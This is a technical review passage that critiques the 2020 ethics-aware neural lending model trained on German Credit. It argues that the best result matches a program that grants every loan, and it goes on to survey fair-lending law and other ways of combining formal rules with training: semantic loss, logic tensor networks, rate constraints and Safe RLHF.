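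### Four parts and three losses

The general objective is the same weighted sum of task loss and ethics loss as for the two-headed network, with the weight called β instead of λ. To produce outputs that both losses can act on, Rossini and colleagues divide the network into four parts:

| Part | Input | Output | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics encoder | The applicant's file | 400 intermediate values | None of its own |
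| Business expert | The encoder's 400 values | 2 probabilities, one per decision | The task label |
| Ethics expert | The encoder's 400 values | 50 probabilities | The signatures of both decisions |
| Ethics-aware output | The 52 probabilities from the two experts | 50 probabilities | The task label, combined with the optimum or the minimum |

The encoder has two layers and the other parts have one each. Both experts start from the encoder's output values, so the errors of both affect how the encoder's weights change. These shared values are meant to capture the combinations of facts that matter for repayment and those that matter for the norms, but the design does not force the encoder to keep the two kinds of combination separate.

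The number 50 comes from multiplying two decisions by five levels of benefit and five levels of ethical risk (2 × 5 × 5). The output can be drawn as two square grids, one for granting and one for refusing, with a row for each level of benefit and a column for each level of risk. The probabilities in all 50 cells add up to 1.

The ethics expert has to learn the ethical consequences of each decision, however likely the bank is to make it. Its targets therefore give granting and refusing a probability of one half each, then spread each half over the 25 cells of its grid according to the signature for that decision. The business expert is trained only to match the task label and receives no direct penalty for decisions with bad ethical consequences.

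The target for the ethics-aware output starts from the probability of each decision according to the task label. If a decision is compliant, its probability goes into the cells favoured by the ethical optimum, and otherwise into those favoured by the ethical minimum. This discards the finer gradations in the signature. For example, granting a loan to a man with two dependants has high benefit and mild risk, while granting one to a woman with two dependants has very high benefit and very low risk, but both decisions are compliant and so get the optimum as their target. The five levels affect the ethics expert, but the last layer learns only whether a decision is compliant, expressed in the same format.

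Each of the three parts with a target has its own loss, the cross-entropy between its output and the target. If y is the target probability of a cell and ŷ is the network's output for it, the cross-entropy is −∑ y log ŷ, which is large when the network gives low probability to cells with high target probability. The general objective has two terms, but the network has three losses: one for the task, one for recognising ethical consequences and one for the combined output. Rossini and colleagues do not write out the full sum or say whether the two ethics losses have the same weight.

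### What the independence assumption leaves out

To fill the 50 cells, Rossini and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

$$y_{ljk} = P(d = d_l)\,P(B = v_j)\,P(R = v_k)$$

Here $d_l$ is a decision, B the overall benefit, R the overall ethical risk, and $v_j$ and $v_k$ their levels. The product equals the joint probability only if the three are independent, which the paper assumes. Strictly, the decision cannot be independent of B and R, because the truth-makers are meant to give granting and refusing different consequences. The formula works if B and R come from the signature for that decision, as they do in the ethics expert's targets. It then assumes only that, for a given applicant and decision, the level of benefit carries no information about the level of risk.

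This can go wrong when rules conflict. Suppose two equally weighted rules apply to a large loan to a poor family. One assigns the loan very high benefit and very high risk, and the other assigns it very low benefit and very low risk. Averaging the rules puts half the probability at each end of the benefit scale, and does the same for risk. Multiplying then puts a quarter of the probability on very high benefit with very low risk, the best cell in the grid, even though both rules assigned that cell zero probability. The problem does not arise when only one truth-maker applies, because it already outputs separate distributions for benefit and risk.

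### One applicant, from rule to decision

Consider a woman with one dependant whom the bank's records label as high risk. Assume that she is not a foreign worker, so that only the motherhood rule applies. The rule gives refusing her low benefit and high ethical risk, and granting her loan the reverse. The paper does not state the width of the bell curves, but their probabilities might look like this:

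| | Very low | Low | Mild | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of refusing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Ethical risk of refusing | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Benefit of granting | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ethical risk of granting | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Suppose the optimum gives benefit a 0.90 probability of being very high, with 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on the levels below. For risk, it uses the same probabilities in reverse order, with 0.90 on very low. The minimum swaps the benefit and risk distributions. If distance means how far probability has to move along the scale, the signature for refusing her is 1.14 from the optimum and 0.30 from the minimum. Refusing therefore violates the norm and granting complies with it, although the task label supports refusing.

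The business expert's target is 0 for granting and 1 for refusing. The ethics expert's target is 0.5 for each decision. The cell for refusing with low benefit and high ethical risk gets 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.125, and so does the cell for granting with high benefit and low ethical risk. The cell for refusing with high benefit and low ethical risk gets 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0008.

For the ethics-aware output, Rossini and colleagues first soften the task label. They call this *smoothing*, and with K possible decisions the formula is:

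$$\hat{d}_l = \frac{d_l + \alpha}{1 + K\alpha}$$

Here $d_l$ is 1 for the decision in the label and 0 for the other, and α sets the amount of smoothing. With two decisions and α = 0.3, the 1 for refusing becomes 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and the 0 for granting becomes 0.3/1.6 = 0.1875. Refusing violates the norm, so its 0.8125 is spread over the cells according to the ethical minimum. The cell for refusing with very low benefit and very high ethical risk gets 0.8125 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.658. Granting complies with the norm, so its 0.1875 is spread according to the optimum, and the cell for granting with very high benefit and very low ethical risk gets about 0.152.

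After training, the lender needs a *decision policy*, a way to turn 50 probabilities into one decision. The *unconstrained policy* adds up all 25 cells for each decision and picks the larger total. If the network reproduces its target exactly, granting gets 0.1875 and refusing gets 0.8125, so the lender refuses the loan. The ethical consequences do not affect these totals, because the policy includes every cell, however bad the consequences it represents.

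The *constrained policy* counts only cells with high or very high benefit and low or very low ethical risk, which leaves four cells for each decision. The optimum puts 0.94 of the benefit probability and 0.94 of the risk probability on the acceptable levels, and the minimum puts only 0.03 of each on those levels. Granting therefore gets 0.1875 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.166. Refusing gets 0.8125 × 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.0007. The lender now grants the loan, although the network and its output are unchanged.

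Without smoothing, granting would start with a probability of 0 and stay at 0 after every multiplication, so the policy would choose refusing, with its 0.0009. Smoothing gives the decision that contradicts the task label a nonzero probability, so the constrained policy can select it. Rossini and colleagues acknowledge that the training targets do not directly promote ethical decisions. The network learns from them to associate compliant decisions with good consequences and other decisions with bad ones, and the policy uses that association to change the decision.

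But the policy relies on the network's estimates. If the network wrongly estimates that a refusal has high benefit and low ethical risk, the constrained policy will allow it. The bank could also run a rule as simple as this one on every new applicant and get the exact signature for each decision. Learning the signatures would make more sense if rules were slow to evaluate, or if they depended on facts that the bank had for old loans but not for new ones.

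The decision can also stop matching the original meaning of the task label. The classes are "low default risk" and "high default risk", and the constrained policy puts this woman in the low-risk class even though the evidence about her repayment has not changed. Anyone who later took the final output as a forecast would be misled. The business expert's probabilities still provide a separate forecast, so the lender could keep both numbers and record that it granted the loan because of the norm.

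In this example, the norm also makes the bank's more expensive mistake more likely. The cost table in the original documentation of German Credit, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), assigns five units to accepting a bad borrower and one to turning away a good one. A bank might accept that cost to support mothers, but a loan the woman cannot repay may do her no good either, and the motherhood rule does not take that into account.

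The same method can also turn an approval into a refusal. A truth-maker for the 40 percent rule could assign very low benefit and very high ethical risk to granting the warehouse worker's loan, and very high benefit and very low ethical risk to refusing it. Her task label is "low default risk", so smoothing would assign 0.8125 to granting and 0.1875 to refusing. The unconstrained policy would grant the loan, but the constrained policy would refuse it.

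### Two meanings of β

In the general objective, β is a weight on the ethics loss. Rossini and colleagues also use the letter for an exponent, which they apply to the probabilities of benefit and risk in the training targets:

$$P_\beta(d_l, v_j, v_k) = P(d = d_l)\,\big(P(B = v_j)\,P(R = v_k)\big)^{\beta}$$

A network large enough to match all its targets could still match them with a very small weight, because the weight doesn't change the targets. The exponent does change them. An exponent of 1 leaves them as they are, but as it falls towards 0 they flatten until they make good and bad consequences equally likely for every decision, and the network can no longer learn anything about ethics from them. Every β value reported with the experiments, from 0.01 to 1, is an exponent.

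Its effect is easy to see for the woman with one dependant. If α stays at 0.3 and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the constrained policy gives these totals:

| Exponent β | Total for granting | Total for refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.001 | Grant |
| 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.019 | Grant |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.100 | Refuse |

At β = 0.1, the ethical minimum is so flat that a good part of the probability for refusing ends up in the four acceptable cells. The constrained policy then selects refusing because it had more probability before the flattening. The lender still applies this policy, but the flattened probabilities do little to separate ethical decisions from unethical ones. The unconstrained totals stay at 0.1875 and 0.8125 for every value of β because flattening only moves probability between cells that the unconstrained policy adds together.

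Smoothing and the exponent also interact. At β = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the constrained policy refuses the loan. If α rises to 1, the starting probability of granting the loan rises from less than a fifth to a third, and the policy grants it. A developer therefore cannot tell from β alone how much influence the norm will have.

The published formula omits the rescaling step. Without it, the target probabilities would add up to more than 1, and their total would approach 25 as β approached 0. The network's best possible output would be the same, because a softmax rescales its output anyway. But the loss would grow with the total, so a smaller β would make the targets less informative while giving them more influence on training.

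### Why the signature added nothing as an input

Rossini and colleagues also tried adding the ethical signature to the network's input, alongside the facts in the loan file. This made no significant difference, so they trained the remaining models on the facts alone. They concluded that the ethics expert could reconstruct the signatures reliably by itself.

This is to be expected, because the signature for a possible decision is computed from the applicant's sex, number of dependants and status as a foreign worker, which the network already has as inputs. Adding the signature saves the network some computation but gives it no new information about the applicant. The published rule also covers only three kinds of applicant and two decisions, so 400 intermediate values can easily represent it.

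The explanation assumes that the input describes the consequences of both decisions, or at least does not depend on which decision the label supports. In the training set, however, each signature belongs to the decision in the task label. If the network received that signature as input, high benefit and low ethical risk for a woman with one dependant would reveal that her label is "low default risk". The network could infer the label this way for anyone covered by a rule, so it would look far more accurate than it was. It could not do this for a new applicant, who has no label yet.

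### What the columns in German Credit contain

German Credit has serious errors in the columns that the two truth-makers depend on. The paper cites the repository as of 2017. A corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), appeared in November 2019, a few months before the paper was published.

The original documentation combines sex and marital status in one column, with a separate code for women who are married, divorced or separated. According to the correction, the bank also used that code for single men. Researchers therefore cannot recover an applicant's sex from the data, and a motherhood rule that relies on this column will also reward some single men. The column for dependants has only two values, each standing for a range, although the original documentation describes it as a number. The example of a woman with one dependant illustrates the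 rule well, but a researcher could not reliably identify such an applicant in the dataset.

The original documentation reverses the codes in the column for foreign workers. It implies that fewer than 5 percent of the borrowers are German, although the data come from a regional bank in southern Germany. Fabris and colleagues note that the reversal does not affect the numerical results of a classifier that uses the column only as a raw feature, since swapping two codes leaves the pattern intact. But a truth-maker depends on what the codes mean. If "cultural inclusiveness" followed the original documentation, it favoured more than 95 percent of the borrowers, nearly all of them Germans, and left out the foreign workers it was supposed to help.

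## What did the lending experiments show?

The 2020 experiment showed that a developer can make the lending network comply with its two rules at whatever rate the bank chooses, but not that the network can identify the applicants the rules favour. The version with perfect compliance and the best overall score probably granted every loan.

### The published results

Rossini and colleagues used all 1,000 loans in German Credit, 700 labelled low risk and 300 labelled high risk. With so few loans, they used *tenfold cross-validation*. They divided the loans into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on each part once. They tried four amounts of smoothing (α) and eight values of the exponent β. For comparison, they trained a plain network with two layers of 320 units on the task labels alone.

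They measured performance on the task by average F1. This is the F1 score for the low-risk class averaged with the F1 score for the high-risk class, so the 300 high-risk loans count as much as the 700 others. Compliance is the share of decisions that comply with the rules. The paper reports these results, all in percent:

| Network and policy | α | β | Average F1 | Compliance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
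| Plain network | – | – | 66.4 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Unconstrained | 0.3 | 0.01 | 63.9 | 78.8 | 75.8 |
| Unconstrained | 0.3 | 0.5 | 63.1 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| Constrained | 0.1 | 0.01 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| Constrained | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60.6 | 85.1 | 80.2 |
| Constrained | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 93.0 | 85.2 |
| Constrained | 0.1 | 0.5 | 41.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 |

The unconstrained policy, which ignores ethical consequences when choosing a decision, improves compliance by only one or two points. With 1,000 loans, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The constrained policy, which counts only outcomes with high benefit and low ethical risk, can raise compliance to 100 percent, but average F1 falls as compliance rises.

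The last column combines the two measures:

$$\text{combined score} = 0.2 \times \text{average F1} + 0.8 \times \text{compliance}$$

The formula works with any two weights that add up to 1. Rossini and colleagues gave compliance a weight of 0.8 because they wanted ethics to take priority. They also used the formula to score the bank's original labels. These labels agree perfectly with themselves and 70 percent of them comply with the rules, so they score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76.

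According to the paper, the ethics-aware networks improve the trade-off in every configuration, but in the table the constrained policy with β at 0.01 scores slightly below the plain network. The paper also reports that the top-scoring version loses less than 20 percent in F1. In the table, F1 drops from the plain network's 66.4 to 41.2, a loss of 25.2 points, or 38 percent.

### A program that grants every loan

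The calculations from here on are not in the paper. They are arithmetic on its published figures.

The top-scoring version of the network had an average F1 of 41.2 percent across the two classes, the same as a program that ignores the loan file and calls everyone low risk. That program finds all 700 low-risk borrowers, and 70 percent of the people it calls low risk are low risk, so its F1 for that class is 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824. It never identifies a high-risk borrower, so its F1 for the other class is 0, and the average is 0.412.

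The program also complies fully with the rules. The published "motherhood fostering" rule never scores refusing a loan as better than granting it. The "cultural inclusiveness" rule is unpublished, but according to the paper, both rules promote the low-risk decision as ethically preferable. Granting a loan therefore never violates either rule. If no rule applies to an applicant, the signature is neutral, and the decision complies as long as ties count as compliance. The program, which learns nothing, therefore has a combined score of 0.2 × 41.2 + 0.8 × 100 = 88.2 and matches the network's top result on all three measures.

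Proving this would require a confusion matrix, which shows how many low-risk and high-risk borrowers the network granted and refused loans. The paper does not include one. A different set of decisions could in principle give the same average F1, but it would also have to comply fully with the rules, which is hard while refusing many people if the rules favour nearly everyone.

The program that grants every loan can beat the plain network because of the choice of weights. It wins whenever F1 has less than about 47 percent of the weight, and at 20 percent it wins by nearly 13 points.

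### Who did the rules cover?

The published figures imply that the rules covered almost every high-risk applicant. The original labels comply with the rules in 70 percent of cases, and 70 percent of the labels are "low risk". Granting a loan never violates a rule, so any violations among the covered applicants must be refusals. If neutral cases count as compliant, nearly all of the 300 high-risk labels must have been violations, which means a rule covered each of those applicants. If neutral cases count as violations, an applicant outside both rules could never receive a compliant decision, and no network could have reached 100 percent compliance.

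The motherhood rule could not have done this alone, because many of the high-risk borrowers are men with fewer than two dependants, whom it doesn't cover. The second rule must have covered them, which suggests that the experiment treated them as foreign workers. The reversed codes in the original documentation of German Credit would have this effect, since they make nearly all the borrowers appear foreign.

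Rossini and colleagues concluded from the 70 percent figure that historical data alone cannot promote ethics. But on this reading, the figure is little more than the share of loans in the dataset that the bank labelled low risk. With the correct codes, most of the men labelled high risk would fall outside both rules, and the original labels would look much more compliant.

The errors in the column for sex cause mistakes about whom the first rule favours, but these hardly change the compliance rate if the second rule already favours lending to nearly everyone. They would matter a great deal to a bank that wanted to know whether it was helping mothers.

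Some of this reasoning depends on the unpublished rule. Granting every loan complies fully as long as both rules promote the low-risk decision, as the paper states, and the assumption about ties holds. The broader claim that any network's compliance nearly equals the share of applicants it classifies as low risk also requires the second rule to cover everyone coded as a foreign worker, with no further conditions, and to count every refusal of such a person as a violation. The 70 percent figure makes it likely that the rule works this way.

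The plain network's published figures are inconsistent. Its accuracy of 76.21 percent and average F1 of 66.4 percent imply that it classified about 84 percent of applicants as low risk. Compliance should be at least about as high as the share of loans granted, but the reported figure is only 77.8 percent. The mismatch would disappear if accuracy were about 74 percent. The accuracy figure may come from a different training run, or averaging over the ten test parts may have affected the numbers. The mismatch weakens the broader claim but does not affect the calculation for a program that grants every loan.

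### The norm as a change of cutoff

If the rules favour granting a loan to every applicant, the constrained policy multiplies the network's probability of granting by a fixed number and its probability of refusing by a smaller one. This amounts to raising the cutoff, the predicted probability of default above which the bank refuses a loan.

If the network predicts with certainty that an applicant will default, and α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, smoothing gives a probability of 0.917 for refusing the loan and 0.083 for granting it. With the same ethical optimum and minimum as in the example of the woman with one dependant, the constrained policy multiplies the probability of refusing by about 0.024 and that of granting by about 0.54. Refusing then scores 0.022 and granting 0.045, so the bank grants the loan. Because this is the worst possible forecast, the bank would refuse nobody at these settings.

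The same calculation for the other settings gives these cutoffs:

| α | β | Calculated cutoff for refusing | Published compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 52 percent | 78.4 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 71 percent | 85.1 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 81 percent | 93.0 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | None: every loan granted | 100.0 percent |

The exact cutoffs assume that the network reproduces its training targets well, and they depend on how the optimum distributes probability, which the paper does not specify. Still, the order matches the published results, and the last row predicts the suspicious result. A bank could get much the same effect without ethics labels by raising the plain network's cutoff.

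A still cruder method, reversing some of the plain network's refusals at random, does almost as well. If compliance equals the share of loans granted, the plain network refuses 222 of the 1,000 applicants, and its average F1 of 66.4 percent means that about 131 of those refused are high risk. To reach 85.1 percent compliance, the bank would keep 149 of the refusals, chosen at random, and about 88 of them would be correct. The average F1 would then be 60.9 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for the ethics-aware network at the same compliance. At 93.0 percent compliance, random reversal gives 52.4 percent and the ethics-aware network gives 53.8 percent.

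The plain network's accuracy casts doubt on the assumption behind this comparison, so the small differences mean little. But if a lottery that doesn't use the rules gets results this close to the network's, there is no good evidence here that learning the rules helped the network choose which refusals to reverse.

### Is a tunable trade-off enough?

Rossini and colleagues' main claim is that developers can tune the balance between business and ethics, and the results support it. They argue that different applications call for different balances. Developers can adjust the balance by changing α and β, which leaves the rules alone. Changing the truth-makers themselves would be cumbersome and would make models hard to compare, because each would have learned from different ethical features. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, for example, the network scores 7.3 points higher than the plain network on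 compliance and 5.8 points lower on F1. At that setting it clearly does more than grant every loan.

They could also defend the top-scoring version. If all of a bank's norms favour lending and nearly every applicant qualifies, the norms support granting every loan. The fault would then lie in the rules, the data and the weights of the combined score, not in the training method.

This is a fair defence of the method, but it also shows that the experiment tested little. The rules covered almost every applicant and never required a refusal, so the network didn't have to learn whom a rule applied to or whether it required granting or refusing the loan. If the experiment had included a rule such as the 40 percent rule, which sometimes requires the bank to turn down a good borrower, a program that grants every loan could not have complied fully.

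Another result in the paper has the same weakness. Rossini and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the plain network decided unethically, and called their own networks' robustness there "striking". Since no rule penalises granting a loan, those cases must be almost entirely refusals. Any method that grants more of these loans will improve compliance, and granting all of them will bring it to 100 percent.

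Average F1 is also a poor guide to what compliance would cost the bank. The dataset's cost table makes a bad loan five times as costly as a wrongful refusal. Under that table, granting all 1,000 loans would cost 1,500 units and refusing all of them would cost 700, although a program that refuses everyone has an average F1 of only 23 percent. These totals do not apply to the bank's real customers, because bad loans are heavily overrepresented in the sample, according to the corrected documentation from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Granting everyone a loan would therefore have cost less in practice, and the bank would need the real default rate to estimate the cost of following its norm.

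### The follow-up on five datasets

Squadrone and colleagues presented a larger set of experiments at an Italian AI conference in 2022. They used German Credit again and added four datasets:

- COMPAS, on whether people charged with crimes in the United States go on to reoffend
- Adult, on the incomes of people in a 1994 US population survey
- a dataset on whether credit card customers default
- a dataset on whether law students pass the bar exam

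They report that the results confirm that the method improves ethical compliance. Success on several tasks would be better evidence than success on German Credit alone, a small set of old loans, because it would show that the method does not depend on that dataset's peculiarities. They have published their code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

However, testing on more datasets would not by itself answer the objection to the 2020 results. If the rules favour the same verdict for everyone they cover, a program that always gives that verdict complies fully, whether the task concerns loans, prison or the bar exam. A higher compliance rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rates for such a program and for a plain network with a different cutoff.

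The choice of data is a second problem. The follow-up links to the original version of German Credit, although the corrected version had been available since 2019. Fabris and colleagues found that fairness researchers used German Credit, Adult and COMPAS more than any other datasets, and questioned whether any of the three is a good general test. Between them, the datasets have contrived prediction tasks, noisy or outdated data, and severe coding mistakes. Several recent fairness studies had also treated sex as a protected characteristic in German Credit, so Rossini and colleagues were not alone in trusting that column.

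### May a lender favour mothers or foreign workers?

Even a network that had learned both rules perfectly might be illegal to use. The rules favour people partly for their sex and possibly for their national origin, and anti-discrimination law protects both characteristics.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, colour, religion, national origin or marital status, among other grounds. It makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, meant for people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. Until 2026, a bank could reserve such a program for women, or for people of a particular national origin. The bank needed a written plan, and the program had to serve people it would probably have refused or offered worse terms under its usual standards.

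The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the Act's regulations, no longer lets for-profit lenders use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such a program. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on April 22 and took effect 90 days later. These lenders may still use other protected characteristics, such as marital status, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise go without credit because of that characteristic. The ban does not cover programs run by nonprofit organisations or those that federal or state law expressly authorises.

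Under the official commentary in the same document, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as age does not count against elderly applicants, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. This would prohibit the motherhood rule as published. It would also prohibit the plain network, because one of the 20 inputs in German Credit combines sex and marital status.

Removing that input might not be enough. The commentary also prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied them to give some people an advantage on that basis. Foreign-worker status is not the same as national origin, but a bank that favoured foreign workers to help people of certain origins would probably fall under this clause. A rule that favoured anyone with dependants, whatever their sex, would be more likely to comply. It might still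 help more women than men, but the CFPB now holds that unequal effects alone do not violate the Act.

This position may not last. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) announced a lawsuit on October 29 by the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts. The center represents the plaintiffs, who want the court to stop the changes, including the new limits on special purpose programs. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Other parts of the government have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies withdrew guidance in August that had encouraged lenders to offer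 special purpose programs to underserved communities.

In the European Union, Directive 2004/113/EC requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, and Directive 2000/43/EC does the same for racial and ethnic origin. Both allow member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to these characteristics. This permission applies to states, so whether a private bank may favour mothers on its own initiative depends largely on national law. The rules for foreign workers differ because the directive on ethnic origin does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 2026, forbids lenders to discriminate by nationality against people who live legally in the EU, but allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

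## How else can formal rules be combined with labelled data?

The 2020 lending network learns from targets that its rules helped to produce, but no rule checks its decisions afterwards. A developer who can state a norm precisely can also penalise violations directly, limit how often they occur, or run the rule on every output before it takes effect. The strictest methods can rule out violations, provided the facts they are given are correct.

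To compare the methods, suppose a lender has a rule that every refusal goes to human review. For one applicant, its network assigns a probability of 0.3 to approving the loan and 0.6 to sending the file to human review.

### Penalties in the loss

A *semantic loss* is large when the network's outputs make a violation likely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it, up to a constant factor, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule:

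$$L_{\text{semantic}}(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

Here α is the rule, $p_i$ is the network's probability for output i, and x runs over every combination of yes and no that satisfies the rule. In the example, only one of the four combinations, refusing the loan without a review, breaks the rule. Its probability is (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.28. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.72, and the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The developer multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the task loss.

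The network can reduce the penalty in more than one way. Raising the probability of review from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.24, and raising the probability of approval from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it to 0.27. A lender who wanted more reviews might get more approvals as well, unless the task labels counteract this.

The formula also treats the outputs as independent. Suppose the lender approves 30 percent of similar applicants and sends the other 70 percent to review, never both. The lender never breaks the rule, but the formula puts the probability of a violation at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The network can reduce that probability only by making its outputs more certain.

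A label is a very simple rule: "This applicant is low risk" constrains a single output, and its semantic loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. More complicated rules can apply to cases that have no label. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 to granting the warehouse worker's loan, the 40 percent rule produces a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether or not anyone knows if she repaid. A lender could therefore apply this loss to past applicants it turned away, whose files have no task label.

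Xu and colleagues tested the value of unlabelled cases on images of handwritten digits, using the rule that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. The rule helped mainly when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled images, it raised accuracy from 78.5 percent to 98.4 percent. When every training image had a label, it raised accuracy only from 99.3 percent to 99.4 percent.

The added computing time depends on the rule. "Exactly one digit" adds no noticeable time, but 20 yes-or-no outputs have more than a million combinations, and a complicated rule may need specialised reasoning software to add up the ones that comply. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule for a new applicant. Training may leave a small semantic loss in exchange for a better fit to the task labels, or the network may comply on the training cases and break the rule on unfamiliar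 ones.

### Rules with degrees of truth

*Logic tensor networks* also turn rules into a training objective. They give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replace logical words with arithmetic. One common choice makes "not a" equal to 1 − a, and "if a then b" equal to 1 − a + ab. In the example, "refused" has a degree of 0.7 and "reviewed" has 0.6, so the review rule has a degree of 1 − 0.7 + 0.42 = 0.72. This happens to match the probability in the semantic loss. Another common choice makes "if a then b" equal to the larger of 1 − a and b, which gives 0.6.

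The wording of a rule can also change the result. If "reviewed" has a degree of truth of 0.6, the usual formula for "or", a + b − ab, gives "reviewed or reviewed" a degree of 0.84, although the two statements mean the same thing. The semantic loss avoids this problem because, for given predictions, it depends only on which combinations of true and false values satisfy the rule.

*Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) applied logic tensor networks to credit. They started with simulated customers whose true quality as borrowers did not depend on their sex, then distorted the recorded facts to imitate reporting errors for women. A network trained on these records treated men and women differently. They measured the disparity with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. They then divided each sex into five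 groups by true quality and added five rules, each requiring the same prediction for women and men in matching groups. After further training, the disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

That comparison was possible because the simulation revealed each customer's true quality. Real lenders don't have this information, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge. In tests on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, they used the network's own predictions instead. They trained it once without fairness rules, ranked the members of each protected group by its output, and required equal predictions for matching fifths of the two rankings.

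The resulting networks met the fairness thresholds on all three datasets and were on average 7.1 percent more accurate than a competing neural network trained under fairness constraints. But ranking people within each group and then equalising the ranks pushes the two groups towards the same rate of favourable decisions, even if they repay at different rates. The German Credit result is also weak evidence about women, because the dataset's column for sex is unreliable.

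The formulas chosen for the logical terms can determine whether the method works. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Greco (2023) in which fairness depended heavily on this choice. The best combination of formulas performed about as well as earlier methods that used no logic. The main benefit is therefore convenience, since a developer can add or change a rule without designing a new loss function.

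Heilmann and colleagues used the framework for *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would receive the same decision if their sex or race were different. Their rule pairs each record with an altered version. For a female law school applicant, the altered record changes her sex and any grades or test scores that her sex may have influenced. A separate model estimates those changes from a diagram of assumed causes, so the rule depends on the accuracy of both the diagram and the estimates. On three datasets, the method achieved better counterfactual fairness than three recent alternatives.

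Their paper also explains how to read a *satisfaction level*, the degree to which a rule is true over a whole dataset. If decisions are yes or no and the developer takes a plain average, a level of 0.95 means that 95 percent of the pairs received matching decisions. The developer can instead choose a stricter average that gives bad cases more weight. With this average's parameter p set to 5, nine complete successes and one complete failure score 0.37 rather than 0.9. If the network outputs scores rather than decisions, the level is harder to interpret, because many tiny differences and one large difference can produce the same number.

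### Limits on the rate of violations

With a penalty, the developer has to guess a weight and then see how many violations remain. With a constraint, the developer states how many are acceptable and lets training find the weight. If V is the rate of violations and ε is the limit, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(V(\theta) - \varepsilon\big)$$

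This is the *Lagrangian form* of the problem. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the total and the multiplier λ to increase it. Suppose the limit is 2 percent, the violation rate is 28 percent, and λ moves by half the difference at each step. λ then rises by 0.13, so violations add more to the total at the next step. Once the rate falls below 2 percent, λ shrinks and the task labels regain influence.

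Constraints suit norms about groups, which no single decision can satisfy or break. *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (2020) uses multipliers for several such norms, including *demographic parity*, which requires each decision to be equally common in every group. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) allows a small tolerance and shows how quickly the number of constraints grows. A lender with two possible decisions and five groups needs 10 constraints for demographic parity and 20 for *equality of odds*, which compares people who had the same true outcome, such as repaying.

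The limit holds only on average, and only if training finds a good solution, which is uncertain for a neural network. It also usually applies to probabilities rather than final decisions, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Suppose a network gives every applicant a 0.49 probability of approval and a 0.49 probability of review. By the independence formula, its violation rate is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26 percent. If the lender acts only on probabilities of at least 0.5, it refuses everyone without review, so the actual violation rate is 100 percent.

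The best-known use of this form with language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Annotators who give a single preference have to combine different concerns into one judgment. For example, someone who compares a useful answer about making poison with a polite refusal has to decide how much usefulness should count.

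Dai and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second, then maximised reward while using a multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. The two sets resemble task labels and ethics labels, except that no formal rule defines harm. The limit applies to the cost model's estimates, so harmful answers that the model misclassifies as harmless don't count against the limit. Later researchers kept the two kinds of label but simplified the training. Wachi and colleagues (2024), for instance, trained for helpfulness and safety in successive steps instead of balancing them throughout.

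### A theorem prover as teacher

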